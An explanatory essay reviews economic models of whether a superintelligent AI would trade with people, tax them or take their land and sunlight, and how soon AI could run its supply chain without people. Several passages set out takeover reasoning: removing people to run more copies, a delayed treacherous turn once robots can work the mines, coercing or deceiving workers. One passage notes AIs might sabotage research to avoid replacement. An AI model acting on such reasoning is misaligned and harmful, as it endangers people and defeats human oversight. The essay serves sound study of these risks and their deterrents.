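This is a good answer to the claim that greater intelligence alone makes trade pointless. But being able to communicate is not enough to protect the weaker party. Enslaved people could talk to their owners. People and horses understood each other well enough to work together for thousands of years, until engines did the same work for less and the number of horses fell steeply.

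Some readers questioned whether there would ever be a period when an AI could take over but would still prefer to trade. One thought an AI strong enough to seize control would also be strong enough to gain by phasing people out. Another replied that AI can't currently do anything without people, and that nobody had explained how it would end this dependence.

### Trade compared with taking

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky replied to people who favour rapid AI development and argue that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. If such an AI built a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that collects all its light, it would have to give up 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the light, less than half a billionth, to leave a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compared this to the French businessman Bernard Arnault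 giving a stranger $77.18, the same share of his $170 billion, which Arnault doesn't do even though he can easily afford it.

Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage compares trade with no trade, but an AI deciding whether to let people keep their sunlight in exchange for work would be comparing trade with taking. Yudkowsky gave the example of Europeans arriving in the Americas, who could have traded peacefully and left people their land. That would have made Europe richer only if those people's labour was worth more to Europe than their land, which was not necessarily true. Similarly, for trade to benefit the AI more than taking the sunlight, Earth would have to use it to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could. Yudkowsky thought it would be rather odd if Earth did. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares also rejected the hope that trade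 would protect people.

In the earlier example of designs and repairs, a person's 5 repairs a day are worth at most 10 designs to an AI that can make 100. If the land and electricity that support this person could instead run another copy of the AI, that copy could make 100 designs a day.

| What the AI does | Its gain per day, in designs |
|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0 |
| Buys 5 repairs at 1 design each | 5 |
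| Buys 5 repairs at the lowest price the person would accept, 0.2 designs each | 9 |
| Forces the person to do 5 repairs for nothing | 10 |
| Removes the person and runs another copy | 100 |

The new copy could do the 5 repairs itself and still make 90 designs. Even if the person's resources could run only a little more than a twentieth of a copy, the AI would gain more by removing the person than by trading one design for each repair.

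Removing the person would cause the AI a one-time loss. If that loss equaled 10,000 designs, the extra 95 designs a day would make up for it in about 105 days. This would matter little to an AI that plans for decades, unless the attempt carried a serious risk of failure.

Salib and Goldstein accept that this problem arises when energy limits the AI. People need energy to live, so an AI that was short of it would do best to take the world's power supply and let people starve. They expect a better result if the AI is short of computer chips. People don't need advanced AI chips to survive, so the AI could save its chips for its most valuable work and hire people to do the rest. In their example, an AI that wants to find prime numbers pays people, perhaps with a vaccine formula, to look after its servers while it uses its computing time to search for primes.

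This changes the last row of the table. If there is no spare chip to run another copy on, the AI gains nothing from the person's land and electricity, so it does better by trading. Salib and Goldstein add that a more capable AI might build fusion reactors, which would end a shortage of energy and leave chips as the limit.

But an AI that is short of chips has a strong reason to build more chip factories, which take land, energy and materials. On this argument, people are safe only while something else limits the supply of chips, such as a shortage of machines or know-how. Their safety therefore depends on what the AI runs out of first, not only on how capable it is, and that shortage could easily change from one decade to the next.

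### Reasons to leave people alone anyway

Defenders of the protection claim have other replies, which don't require human work to be worth more than the resources people live on.

A war destroys things that both sides want. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40% from fighting, so any peaceful split that gives both more than 40% is better for both. The table below extends their example to stronger AIs.

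| AI's chance of winning | Share the war destroys | AI's expected share from war | People's expected share from war | Extra share to divide in peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 95% | 20% | 76% | 4% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 98.9% | 0.1% | 1% |

Peace is better for both sides in every row, but as the AI gets stronger people have less to bargain with. In the last row the most they could get is 1.1%. That might still be plenty to live on if the AI keeps its word, but an AI that grew stronger would have reason to ask for new terms. Barnett's critic described the extreme case, in which AIs offer people a painless death if they don't resist. Even that deal would be better for both sides than a painful war that people were certain to lose.

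Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to ensure that AIs would lose a lot by going to war. Even an off switch that worked only some of the time would help. So would an emergency system to cripple the production of advanced AI chips, since losing that production would hurt AIs far more than people. This is a sensible way to deter an AI that can't find and disable the system first.

Another reply is that people need very little. Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault is a bit unfair here, because Arnault doesn't take $77 from strangers, whereas the AI would have to take away sunlight that Earth already has. If courts or other AIs punished theft, the gain would be too small to be worth the trouble. But this reply still depends on there being some deterrent, even if a weak one would be enough.

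An AI would also have to expand into space before it could spare people at little loss to itself. While it was confined to Earth, people would be using much of the best land and nearly all the power stations, and they might build a rival AI. The AI would therefore lose the most by sparing people at about the time it first became able to get rid of them.

Other AIs might protect human property to keep their own property safe. Barnett pointed out that even the most capable AI can expect newer ones to overtake it, so it has reason to support a rule against robbing the weak, much as young people support protections for the elderly because they will be old one day.

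The weakness of this reply is that AIs could agree to respect one another's property but make an exception for humans. European settlers in the Americas generally respected one another's property while they took land from the people already living there. AIs would have little to fear from such an exception, since none of them will ever become human. People would be safer if their property were thoroughly mixed with that of AIs. If both owned shares in the same companies, for example, it would be hard to cancel the human shares without making every other owner nervous.

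Finally, an AI might care about people a little. Yudkowsky's claim was about superintelligences that don't care, and a commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* accepted it for that case. But companies train AIs on an enormous amount of human writing, and some weak concern for people could plausibly result. Salib and Goldstein mention a related possibility, which they call speculative, that such AIs might prefer people to do certain tasks.

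Very little concern for people would be enough for an AI to leave Earth its sunlight. If the AI valued resources in proportion to their amount and gave all the Sun's light a value of 1, it would let that sunlight through as long as it valued people's survival at more than 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰. An AI that had to decide while still confined to Earth would need to care far more, because sparing people would mean giving up a much larger share of the resources it could have.

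The AI would also have to care about people in a way that protected them. Very rich people give things away, but they choose what to give. Jeff Bezos paid to raise Apollo rocket engines from the sea floor and gave them to museums, which was generous but did little for anyone who needed $77. An AI with a mild interest in people might keep only scans of their brains, or a few thousand living people in a reserve. If slight concern does save people, it will be because of the AI's final goals and not trade, so this reply doesn't support the claim that trade protects people from an AI that doesn't care about them at all.

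### What each side must show

Salib and Goldstein compare a one-time gain from attacking with an endless income from trade. The example of the extra AI copy instead compares a one-time loss from attacking with an endless income from the land. Each result depends mostly on which income is treated as endless. A fair comparison would count the AI's income after an attack as well as its income from trade, subtract the losses from fighting, and allow for the risk of defeat.

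Those who expect trade to protect people must therefore show that an AI would earn less by running the world's farms, mines and power stations without people than by trading with the people who run them now. They must also show that the advantage of trading will last, or that the law will still bind AIs after it ends. Those who also want to give AIs legal rights must show that a misaligned AI with those rights is safer than one under strict control.

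Their critics must show that an AI could take these resources without wrecking them and then keep everything running on its own. It would need to repair its power stations and replace its chips, or the income from the land would soon stop. The critics also need reasons to think that rival AIs would not stop it and that it would not care about people at all.

Yudkowsky's essay does not address most of this, because it assumes an AI that can already enclose the Sun. Salib and Goldstein agree that legal rights would not restrain an AI that powerful. Their proposal is for earlier AIs that could do great damage but would still need someone to maintain the servers.

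## Formal models of when an AI takes, trades or holds back, 2016 to 2026

In Salib and Goldstein's game, peace is the better choice partly because an AI that wins a war earns nothing afterwards. Other models of the choice between trading and taking make different assumptions about what an AI can do for itself, and their results are very different. In one, the AI strips the resources from any region whose fate it doesn't care about, while in another it never takes anything by force.

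### A region the AI does not care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned Omohundro's argument about resources into theorems. They were replying in part to Hall, who had suggested that powerful AIs would behave ethically to gain from trade, and to Frank Tipler, who thought resources were so abundant that AIs would leave people alone.

Their model divides the universe into regions and has a single agent that acts in all of them. People appear only as part of the region they live in. What the agent can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there, and resources include machines and techniques as well as energy and matter. The agent scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. It is indifferent to a region if every possible state of that region gets the same score.

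Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region where people live, but some series of actions there would bring in resources without permanently using any up. Building solar panels is an example, since it takes energy that the panels later replace. If the extra resources would let the agent score higher elsewhere, then every optimal plan involves taking resources from the people's region.

A little concern for the region does not change this. Let *u* be the best score the agent can reach elsewhere without the region's resources, *v* the score it can reach with them, and *c* the most that the state of the people's region can add to or subtract from the total. The agent is certain to take something if

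*v* > *u* + *c*.

With *u* = 100, *v* = 130 and *c* = 20, the AI takes something. If *c* is 40 instead, the theorem doesn't determine whether it does.

A toy example shows how an agent that is indifferent to people can harm them. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a zero into a one. Suppose the people's region has four bits, and the agent cares only about another region, which has four zeros. If it leaves the people's bits alone, it has to burn two of the zeros to convert the other two, so it ends with two ones. If it burns the people's bits instead, it ends with four. An agent that also wanted ones in the people's region would convert some bits there and burn the rest, so people would still lose the pattern they preferred.

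The theorem counts buying something as an action that brings in resources, so it shows only that the agent won't ignore the region. Whether the agent trades with people or strips the region depends on which brings in more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade may be the easiest way to get resources while the AI is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Once the AI can get far more by rearranging the region, and people can't stop it, it does that instead.

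They doubt that an AI would leave the Earth alone because it has too few resources. A square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds on the order of 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. Burning all of that matter would therefore yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. Sunlight is the lasting source of energy, and to collect it the AI would have to cover land that people now use.

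The model leaves out resistance. Its agent knows exactly what each action will lead to, so an attack never fails by surprise. The model therefore can't represent the deterrence Shulman described, where an AI holds back because it might lose. Anyone who applies the theorem to real people has to add what the agent would lose by fighting them, and the answer may depend mostly on the size of that loss.

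### An AI that fears its own successor

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), by the economist Joshua Gans, gives a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on people's strength. It starts with the "jungle" economy that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2007, in which everyone is ranked by strength and the stronger can take whatever the weaker have. The stronger lose nothing by using their strength, and the weak can't unite. If an AI that always wants more paperclips is stronger than everyone else, it takes everything.

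A new AI has no strength, though, and must spend resources to gain it. It can then take whatever weaker people hold. Suppose people hold 100 units in total, spread evenly from the weakest to the strongest, and the AI must spend 30*y*² units to become stronger than a share *y* of them. Each increase in strength then gains the AI more than it spends, so it takes everything and has a net gain of 70. If it must spend 100*y*² instead, it does best to stop halfway. It takes 50, spends 25, and leaves the stronger half alone.

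Gans then changed the model by assuming that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, and that it can become more powerful only by switching on one that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would be stronger than the paperclip maker and would take its resources, along with everyone else's, for its own purpose. The paperclip maker foresees this, so it never switches the specialist on. It does switch on research AIs, because they gain no power and it can withhold resources from them.

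So the AI stays too weak to rob anyone and gets what it needs by voluntary trade. Gans concludes that such an AI cannot make people worse off, but that goes too far even if the earlier steps of the argument are right. Voluntary trade benefits the people who take part, but a rich AI that bought most of a country's electricity would raise the price for everyone else.

The restraint depends on the two assumptions about specialists. Gans considered whether the paperclip maker could build a specialist that would hand over its winnings and then stop. He doubted it, because the specialist could never be sure its job was finished and would keep gathering power in case it wasn't. But he left open whether a single AI could grow more powerful by learning and still hold itself to its original goal. If it could, the first result would hold again and the AI might take everything.

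Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, reached a similar conclusion without those assumptions. He argued that if people can't make sure a more capable AI will share their goals, an AI faces the same problem with its own successor. Copying the goal is not enough, because an AI that wants to make paperclips itself would compete for metal with a successor that also wants to make paperclips itself.

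Training the successor on the same objective is not enough either, because an AI often learns to value something that accompanied success in training. If both AIs are trained to make paperclips, the first may come to value bending metal, while its successor may discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would consider the metal wasted because it was cast rather than bent.

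When an AI would begin to have this fear depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger in that, and making a successor share its goals. Salib expects it to recognise the danger first, because most people can follow the argument, far fewer can improve an AI, and nobody knows how to guarantee an AI's goals. An AI of roughly human ability would then put off improving itself until it could make a successor share its goals. He adds that if this turned out to be easier than improving an AI, that would be good news, since people could presumably do it too.

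Salib writes about self-improvement, but his argument also has a consequence for trade. An AI that is afraid to redesign its own mind can still become more capable by renting computers, buying software or paying a laboratory to run an experiment, all of which mostly leave its goals unchanged. Salib considers better hardware a fairly low-risk improvement, but he notes that an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people would have a good chance of noticing. An AI that could buy chips would not need to build the factory.

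This gives the capability claim some support independent of the division of labour. It gives the cooperation claim much less, because an AI's goals stay intact whether it steals computing time or rents it.

An AI may also have less to fear from building its own successor than from waiting for people to replace it. Salib points out that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI that expected this might prefer a successor with a 30% chance of sharing its goals to a company's next model with almost no chance. He suggests that AIs might instead sabotage human research to prevent their own replacement, which would hardly count as cooperation. Agents already do AI research, but people train and instruct them to do it, so this is weak evidence about what an AI with its own goals would choose.

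### Machines that favour making machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models AI in a competitive economy, and no AI in the model steals or plans anything. People own all the firms, and the firms decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always turn a machine off.

The economy uses hardware and a fixed supply of electricity to make output, which can become either new hardware or goods for people. Software inside each machine sets the split. It devotes the first *h* units of output to new machines with the same software, and the rest to goods. The efficient value of *h* is 1, so each machine makes one replacement for itself and then makes goods for people.

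Suppose, purely for illustration, that *H* units of hardware, with all the electricity, produce 4*H*/(1 + *H*) units of output.

| | Hardware in use | Output | New hardware | Goods for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient economy | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Machines make only machines | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Total output is higher in the second row, and people get none of it.

Now an error in copying the software produces a few machines with *h* slightly above 1. If buyers can read the software perfectly, the price of these machines can fall to zero. Firms then earn nothing by making more of them, so the machines get less electricity and stop spreading. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the rest and make more copies. The efficient economy is then unstable, and the only stable outcome is the one where machines make only machines.

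The most important result concerns buyers who can check machines almost perfectly. They see how many copies a machine made, with a small random error. Ely and Szentes consider the harshest possible treatment, in which buyers destroy all of a machine's copies whenever the reading is too high for a normal machine. The average number of copies a faulty machine leaves is then *h* times its chance of passing the check. The table below gives this average when errors never exceed a tenth of a machine and small errors are more likely than large ones (a triangular distribution).

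| Extra copies the machine makes | Chance of passing the check | Average copies that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 1.005 |
| 2% | 98% | 0.9996 |
| 5% | 87.5% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 |

A machine that makes 1% extra copies spreads, although one that makes many extra dies out. In this example, the benefit is proportional to the excess while the chance of detection grows with its square, so a small enough excess always gives a net gain. Ely and Szentes conclude that if the checks are at all imperfect, only the machine-only economy is stable.

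But the theorem doesn't show how long this would take. With the figures in the table, the faulty machines double in number about every 140 rounds. If better checks made the errors ten times smaller, the fastest-spreading fault would take nearly 14,000 rounds to double.

The conclusion also holds only if the largest errors are very rare. If every error up to a tenth were equally likely, a machine with 1% extra copies would pass only 95% of the time and leave 0.96 copies on average, so strict checks could eliminate it.

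A more questionable assumption is that machines load their own software onto the new hardware and nobody replaces it. If people installed a checked master copy every time, an error would last only one generation. Companies can do that with a finished model today. It is much harder when one AI helps to train the next, because a slight bias may not show up in any file that people know how to check.

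Like Hall's accountant, the machines in this model serve paying customers in a competitive market, but people still end up with nothing. Buyers can punish only what they can detect, so they don't necessarily control an AI that takes part in markets.

### Taxing people instead of robbing them

Henry Thompson's *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* gives the fullest model of the choice between trade and theft. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, released it in November 2025 and revised it in June 2026. A 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, welcomed the paper as a serious contribution but warned against treating any single paper as conclusive.

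The superintelligence in Thompson's model gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. At first, people are strong enough to punish it for stealing. Stealing is worth more to the AI than buying if people do nothing, but less if they take the zinc back and impose a penalty. Punishing the AI also leaves people worse off, so they do it only if they would lose less than by tolerating the theft. If they would lose 10 by tolerating a theft and 4 by punishing it, the threat is credible and the AI buys the zinc. If they would lose 15 by punishing it, the AI steals the zinc and goes unpunished.

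Thompson then considers what happens as people lose their defences, starting with the ability to punish. Suppose several equally strong AIs each control an area, and no government can punish them. People can still move part of their zinc production to an area where the local AI takes less. An AI that takes everything now will have less to take later, so it may prefer to take a moderate share and keep production in its area. This protection disappears if the AIs collude, or if one becomes much stronger than the others.

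In the next case people have nowhere to go, and the AI holds back only because it wants their future output. If it took everything, they would have no reason to produce much zinc the following year. Thompson's reasoning follows the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting claim on his subjects' output gains more by taxing them than by plundering them.

The same formula covers both cases. Let *S* be what the AI gains in the first round if it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later round after doing so, and *T* what it gets every round if it takes only a moderate share. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value to the AI of one unit in the next round compared with one unit now. A patient AI has a δ close to 1. Taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

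δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left side is the discounted loss the AI would suffer later if it took everything, and the right side is what it gives up now by not doing so. If *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, the condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI taxes people if δ is at least two thirds.

| Patience (δ) | Value of taxing forever | Value of taking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 |
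| 0.67 (two thirds) | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 |

Theft is unattractive in this model because it destroys the AI's future income. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since software can have backups and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that could run indefinitely might still lose its position to a rival. If it puts the chance of that at 40% per round, its δ can't be above 0.6, and in this example it takes everything at once.

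Once it no longer faces punishment, even the patient AI never buys zinc, because taking a share for nothing is better for it than paying. The model therefore gives an AI a reason to hold back, but not to trade with the people it spares, who give up a share and get nothing in return.

Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery. An owner who wants the most output over many years would provide food, health care and schooling wherever these paid for themselves. He thinks this would protect against pointless cruelty, and it probably would. But it would not protect anyone whose future work was worth less than their food, such as a person too old to work.

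He also suggests that the AI might limit its own powers. If people trusted it to keep to a fixed tax rate, they might produce more. An AI that takes 40% of an output of 100 would gain by promising to take only 30% if that raised output to 150, because it would then collect 45 instead of 40. Nobody could enforce the promise, so people would have to believe that the AI valued the extra zinc in later years more than one large seizure.

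### Payment in advance

In Thompson's final case, the AI has only one chance to take zinc, perhaps because many AIs have a weak claim to the same supply, so it has no stake in what people produce later. Thompson adapted the game from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in late precolonial west central Africa.

People choose first whether to produce a surplus or only what they need for themselves. If there is a surplus, the AI steals it, so people don't produce one. The AI can then steal the little they have, ignore them and do something else, or pay now for zinc that they will produce later. Let *E* be the value of the zinc to the AI after it has paid, *I* the value of ignoring people, and β the discount for waiting. The AI pays in advance if

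β ≥ *I*/*E*.

If *E* is 50 and *I* is 30, β has to be at least 0.6. People keep their side of the bargain because the AI would otherwise take what they have. The AI's strength makes it unsafe for people to own a surplus, but it also makes their promises to the AI believable.

Thompson calls this the bleakest scenario, but if the AI is patient enough, people get their highest payoff in the game. They get paid for their zinc, whereas an AI that taxed them would give nothing in return. If the AI is too impatient, people produce only for themselves.

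People have bargaining power in this game because nobody can steal refined zinc that hasn't been produced yet. But the ore, land and sunlight already exist, so people can withhold only their work. An AI with its own mining machines would not need to pay them for that work, and an AI that could supervise people for long enough might force them to do it.

### When the AI can do the work itself

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. These conditions don't include whether the AI needs human labour, a question the models treat very differently.

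| Model | Does the AI need human labour? | What could hold the AI back |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Only if trade is the best way to get resources | The cost of taking the resources |
| Gans | No, people only hold resources | Fear of a stronger offspring |
| Ely and Szentes | No, machines produce everything | Buyers who can read the software |
| Thompson | Yes, for all future zinc | The loss of human output |

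In the machine economy, people own the firms and the electricity but do no work, so production continues even when they have nothing to consume. Adding human labour would change this result. If the machines needed human mechanics, and the mechanics needed food, an economy that made only machines would soon stop. To keep running, the economy would have to produce enough goods to keep the mechanics alive, though not necessarily anyone else.

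Taking human labour out of Thompson's model has the opposite effect. In his model, *s*, the AI's earnings after it has taken everything, is low because only discouraged people are left to produce zinc. If machines could work the mines, *s* would be higher. The next table keeps *S* at 100 and *T* at 40.

| AI's income per round after taking everything (*s*) | Patience (δ) needed for the AI to prefer taxing |
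|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | No value is high enough |

Once *s* reaches *T*, being patient no longer gives an AI a reason to hold back from taking everything. If *s* is 50, taking everything is worth 550 to an AI with a δ of 0.9, while taxing is worth 400. A more patient AI gives more weight to later years, when it would earn more without people than with them.

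The AI can also wait, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Suppose it needs ten rounds to build mining machines that will raise *s* from 10 to 50. With the same δ of 0.9, taxing people for those ten rounds and then taking everything is worth about 452, compared with 400 for taxing forever. Thompson's formula leaves this option out, so an AI could tax people moderately for years for the reasons he gives and then take everything.

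Thompson briefly discusses an AI that is already self-sufficient. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might do great harm as a side effect, for example through pollution, and that people might be able to bribe it to do less harm. The bribe would have to be something the AI wanted and could not simply take, and it would not help against an AI that wanted people's land and sunlight.

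## How long AI will need people, the debate of 2025 and 2026

In Thompson's model, an AI doesn't take everything because it would lose what people would go on to produce. That loss shrinks as machines take over the work, so the cooperation claim is strongest while AI cannot run its own supply chain. In 2025 and 2026, several writers tried to estimate when AI will be able to do so, and their answers range from in about five years to never.

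### A population of AIs with no people

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own. She was tired of arguments over whether existing systems already count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many definitions. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a more concrete milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

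Whether an AI passes the test depends on what equipment people have installed as well as on how clever the AI is. A brilliant AI would probably fail if people still maintained the power stations by hand, because the grid might go down before the AI could build robots to maintain it.

Cotra's essay, first published in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, lists what the AIs would have to do. Just to stay switched on, they would have to repair and eventually replace the power supply, the chips and the buildings around them. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Then they would need to mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers with lithography machines, and build more data centres and power plants. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat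 and pollution from their own industry, and survive rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

She thought a population of AIs that could carry on if a plague killed everyone might exist within five years, and more likely than not would exist within ten, by early 2036.

The later items on Cotra's list make her milestone hard to meet. An AI that planned only twenty years ahead could run partly on existing chips and spare parts, and wouldn't need a substitute for every mineral. So killing everyone might stop being suicidal for some AIs a little before that milestone.

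An AI that wants to survive has to be self-sufficient before it kills everyone, but not before it takes control. Cotra thought AIs could plausibly rule the world while people still did important physical jobs for them, much like the zinc producers in Thompson's model. AIs could also become self-sufficient partly by deceiving or coercing people into building what they needed. So needing people gives an AI a much stronger reason not to exterminate them than not to dominate them.

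### From barely managing to doing better alone

In a later essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divided the end of AI's dependence on people into stages. In every major industry today, removing the people would stop production entirely. Tractors and combine harvesters do a huge amount of farm work, but they would sit idle without people to operate them.

She calls the first stage adequacy. Machines in an industry reach it when they can produce something without people, however slowly and badly. They reach parity when losing the machines would slow the industry more than losing the people. The last stage is supremacy, where output would rise if the people left. Chess is already at this stage, since a person helping a chess program can at best agree with its moves.

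The figures below are invented to show how the stages differ. Each row sets the output of people and machines together at 100.

| Stage | Together | Machines without people | People without machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 2 | 70 |
| Parity | 100 | 40 | 39 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 101 | 5 |

Suppose these figures describe the whole economy, and an AI gets 40 of every 100 that it and people produce together. At adequacy, it could survive without people, but it would get 2 instead of 40. At parity, it would get 40 either way. It would then have no reason to keep people around except to avoid the losses and risks of a fight, even though people would still account for more than half of the joint output. If the AI's share were 80 instead of 40, it would have a reason to keep people around for longer, but they would have much less to live on during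 that time.

Cotra applied the stages to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole chain of chips, factories and power plants. She thought AI agents had probably not reached adequacy even in research. She expected that if they replaced all human researchers, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she expected adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year, because millions of AI researchers would by then have taken over from thousands of people.

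The resulting AIs, she argued, would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AIs in enough places and building enough robots. People who disagree about dates mostly disagree about how long this would take.

Adequacy may also be hard to notice. No company would hand its research to AIs that could only just do it, so nobody would see that they could. The AIs might not know either, and an AI unsure whether it could keep the power on has good reason to be careful.

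### Ten years or fifty

In June 2026 the magazine Asterisk published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an exchange between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology in his newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra kept to her estimate of better than even odds that AI would no longer need people within ten years. Lee put the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median was fifty years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

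Lee based his argument on machines he had reported on. Six years earlier, he had visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee wasn't sure exactly why, but he suspected that the robots needed repairs and people to look after them, and that profits were thin.

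His other example was Waymo, the driverless taxi company. Ten years ago its software handled 99% of situations correctly, and people tried to extrapolate to 99.99%. It was very hard to predict how long it would take to cut failures from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The taxis now work, but Lee expects Waymo to need years more to build enough cars and get permission to run them.

These two examples are fair warnings about machines in the physical world, but they are weaker evidence about chip factories, where profits are much larger than in food delivery. Cotra's forecast also assumes AIs far more intelligent than the software in either example. That intelligence could shorten the engineering, but it would do less to speed up permits.

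Cotra and Lee also disagreed about why humanoid robots aren't yet useful. Cotra leaned towards blaming the software, in which case better software could make existing bodies useful almost at once. Lee thought the bodies were inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades. Clara Collier, their interviewer, pointed out that robots might use other kinds of sensor, as driverless cars do.

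Binder (2026) takes Cotra's side in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s and have performed surgery through machines. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch. Evidently a crude hand can do a lot under skilled control. But as Binder says, remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, so its users could tolerate expensive machines that needed a lot of attention. His examples don't show that robots can be cheap and durable.

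The cost of repairing robots could determine how long AI will need people. Binder supposes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour. It pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Lee imagines a robot that goes back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. At the same $30 an hour, it saves about $5,000 in that week, so its owner loses money if the repair costs more than that.

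### How many robots, and how soon

In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025, Cotra expected AIs to beat the best human experts at all remote work by the early 2030s. Cotra thought they might be able to run the robots and factories that make more AIs only a year or two later. Lee thought it would take ten to twenty years just to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots.

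In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, and at that rate it would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. They put little weight on this projection, because the trend starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

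The part most likely to run short is the precision reducer, a gear unit between a motor and a joint that lowers speed to increase force. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the report's typical humanoid uses six. If all of them went into humanoids, they would be enough for 500,000 robots, about thirty times the output of 2025. More dexterous hands would need many more reducers. But reducers are much easier to make than chips and don't need clean rooms.

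Denain and Rivière then imagined that robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027 and that money was no obstacle. New factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. By the end of 2030, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million was plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. They assumed that ordinary engineers and managers ran the expansion, and they mostly left out robots that build robots, so very capable AIs might expand production faster.

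These numbers make Cotra's figure of a year or two look short, unless AIs can get by with fewer robots than Lee expects. In the exchange with Lee, she said an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. The world could build that many within a few years of the boom. Reaching 100 million is much harder and depends on how long the robots last. The table assumes that factories make 10 million robots a year and that nobody repairs broken ones.

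| Working life of a robot | Most robots working at one time |
|---|---|
| One week | 192,000 |
| One year | 10 million |
| Ten years | 100 million |

Better factories can't make up for robots that break after a week. Cotra asked whether doubling production every year would settle the argument, as it has for solar panels and batteries. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production starts to grow, but he thought making robots durable was more like fixing the last few errors in Waymo's software, where nobody could predict from a trend when the work would be finished.

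### How few people would be enough

Cotra also proposed weaker milestones, at which AIs would still need people, but far fewer than now, or only people without special training. She guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AIs, and Lee agreed. Thirty million would be less than half a percent of the world's population. Those workers also rely on farmers, doctors and teachers, and Collier doubted that anyone could neatly separate the chip industry from the rest of the economy. But an AI that cared only about keeping its chips running would already have no direct use for most people.

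Cotra thought that if an AI came to need only a few thousand people, it could rely on a small group whom it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. Its dependence on people would then hardly restrain it.

The work might not take much skill either. An AI with the expertise could direct untrained people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. These workers would have very little bargaining power, because almost anyone could replace them. In the earlier example of designs and repairs, the price of a repair would fall towards 0.2 designs, the least a person would accept.

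Lee doubted that a thousand people would be nearly enough, because the remaining jobs are so scattered. Somebody has to be at a mine in Chile, and somebody else has to climb a telephone pole or crawl under a building to connect a cable. A robot might do 99% of each job, but a person would still have to be nearby for the rest. He suggested tens of millions of people, then said he didn't know whether the number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

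### From the mine to the repair crew

The chain starts with raw materials. Driverless trucks already carry ore at some large mines, but people still maintain the equipment and deal with whatever the machines can't. Binder notes that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would hardly slow an automated economy. But an industry can depend on mines that account for little of its spending. If the people who run a quartz mine stopped work, the chip industry would have a serious problem.

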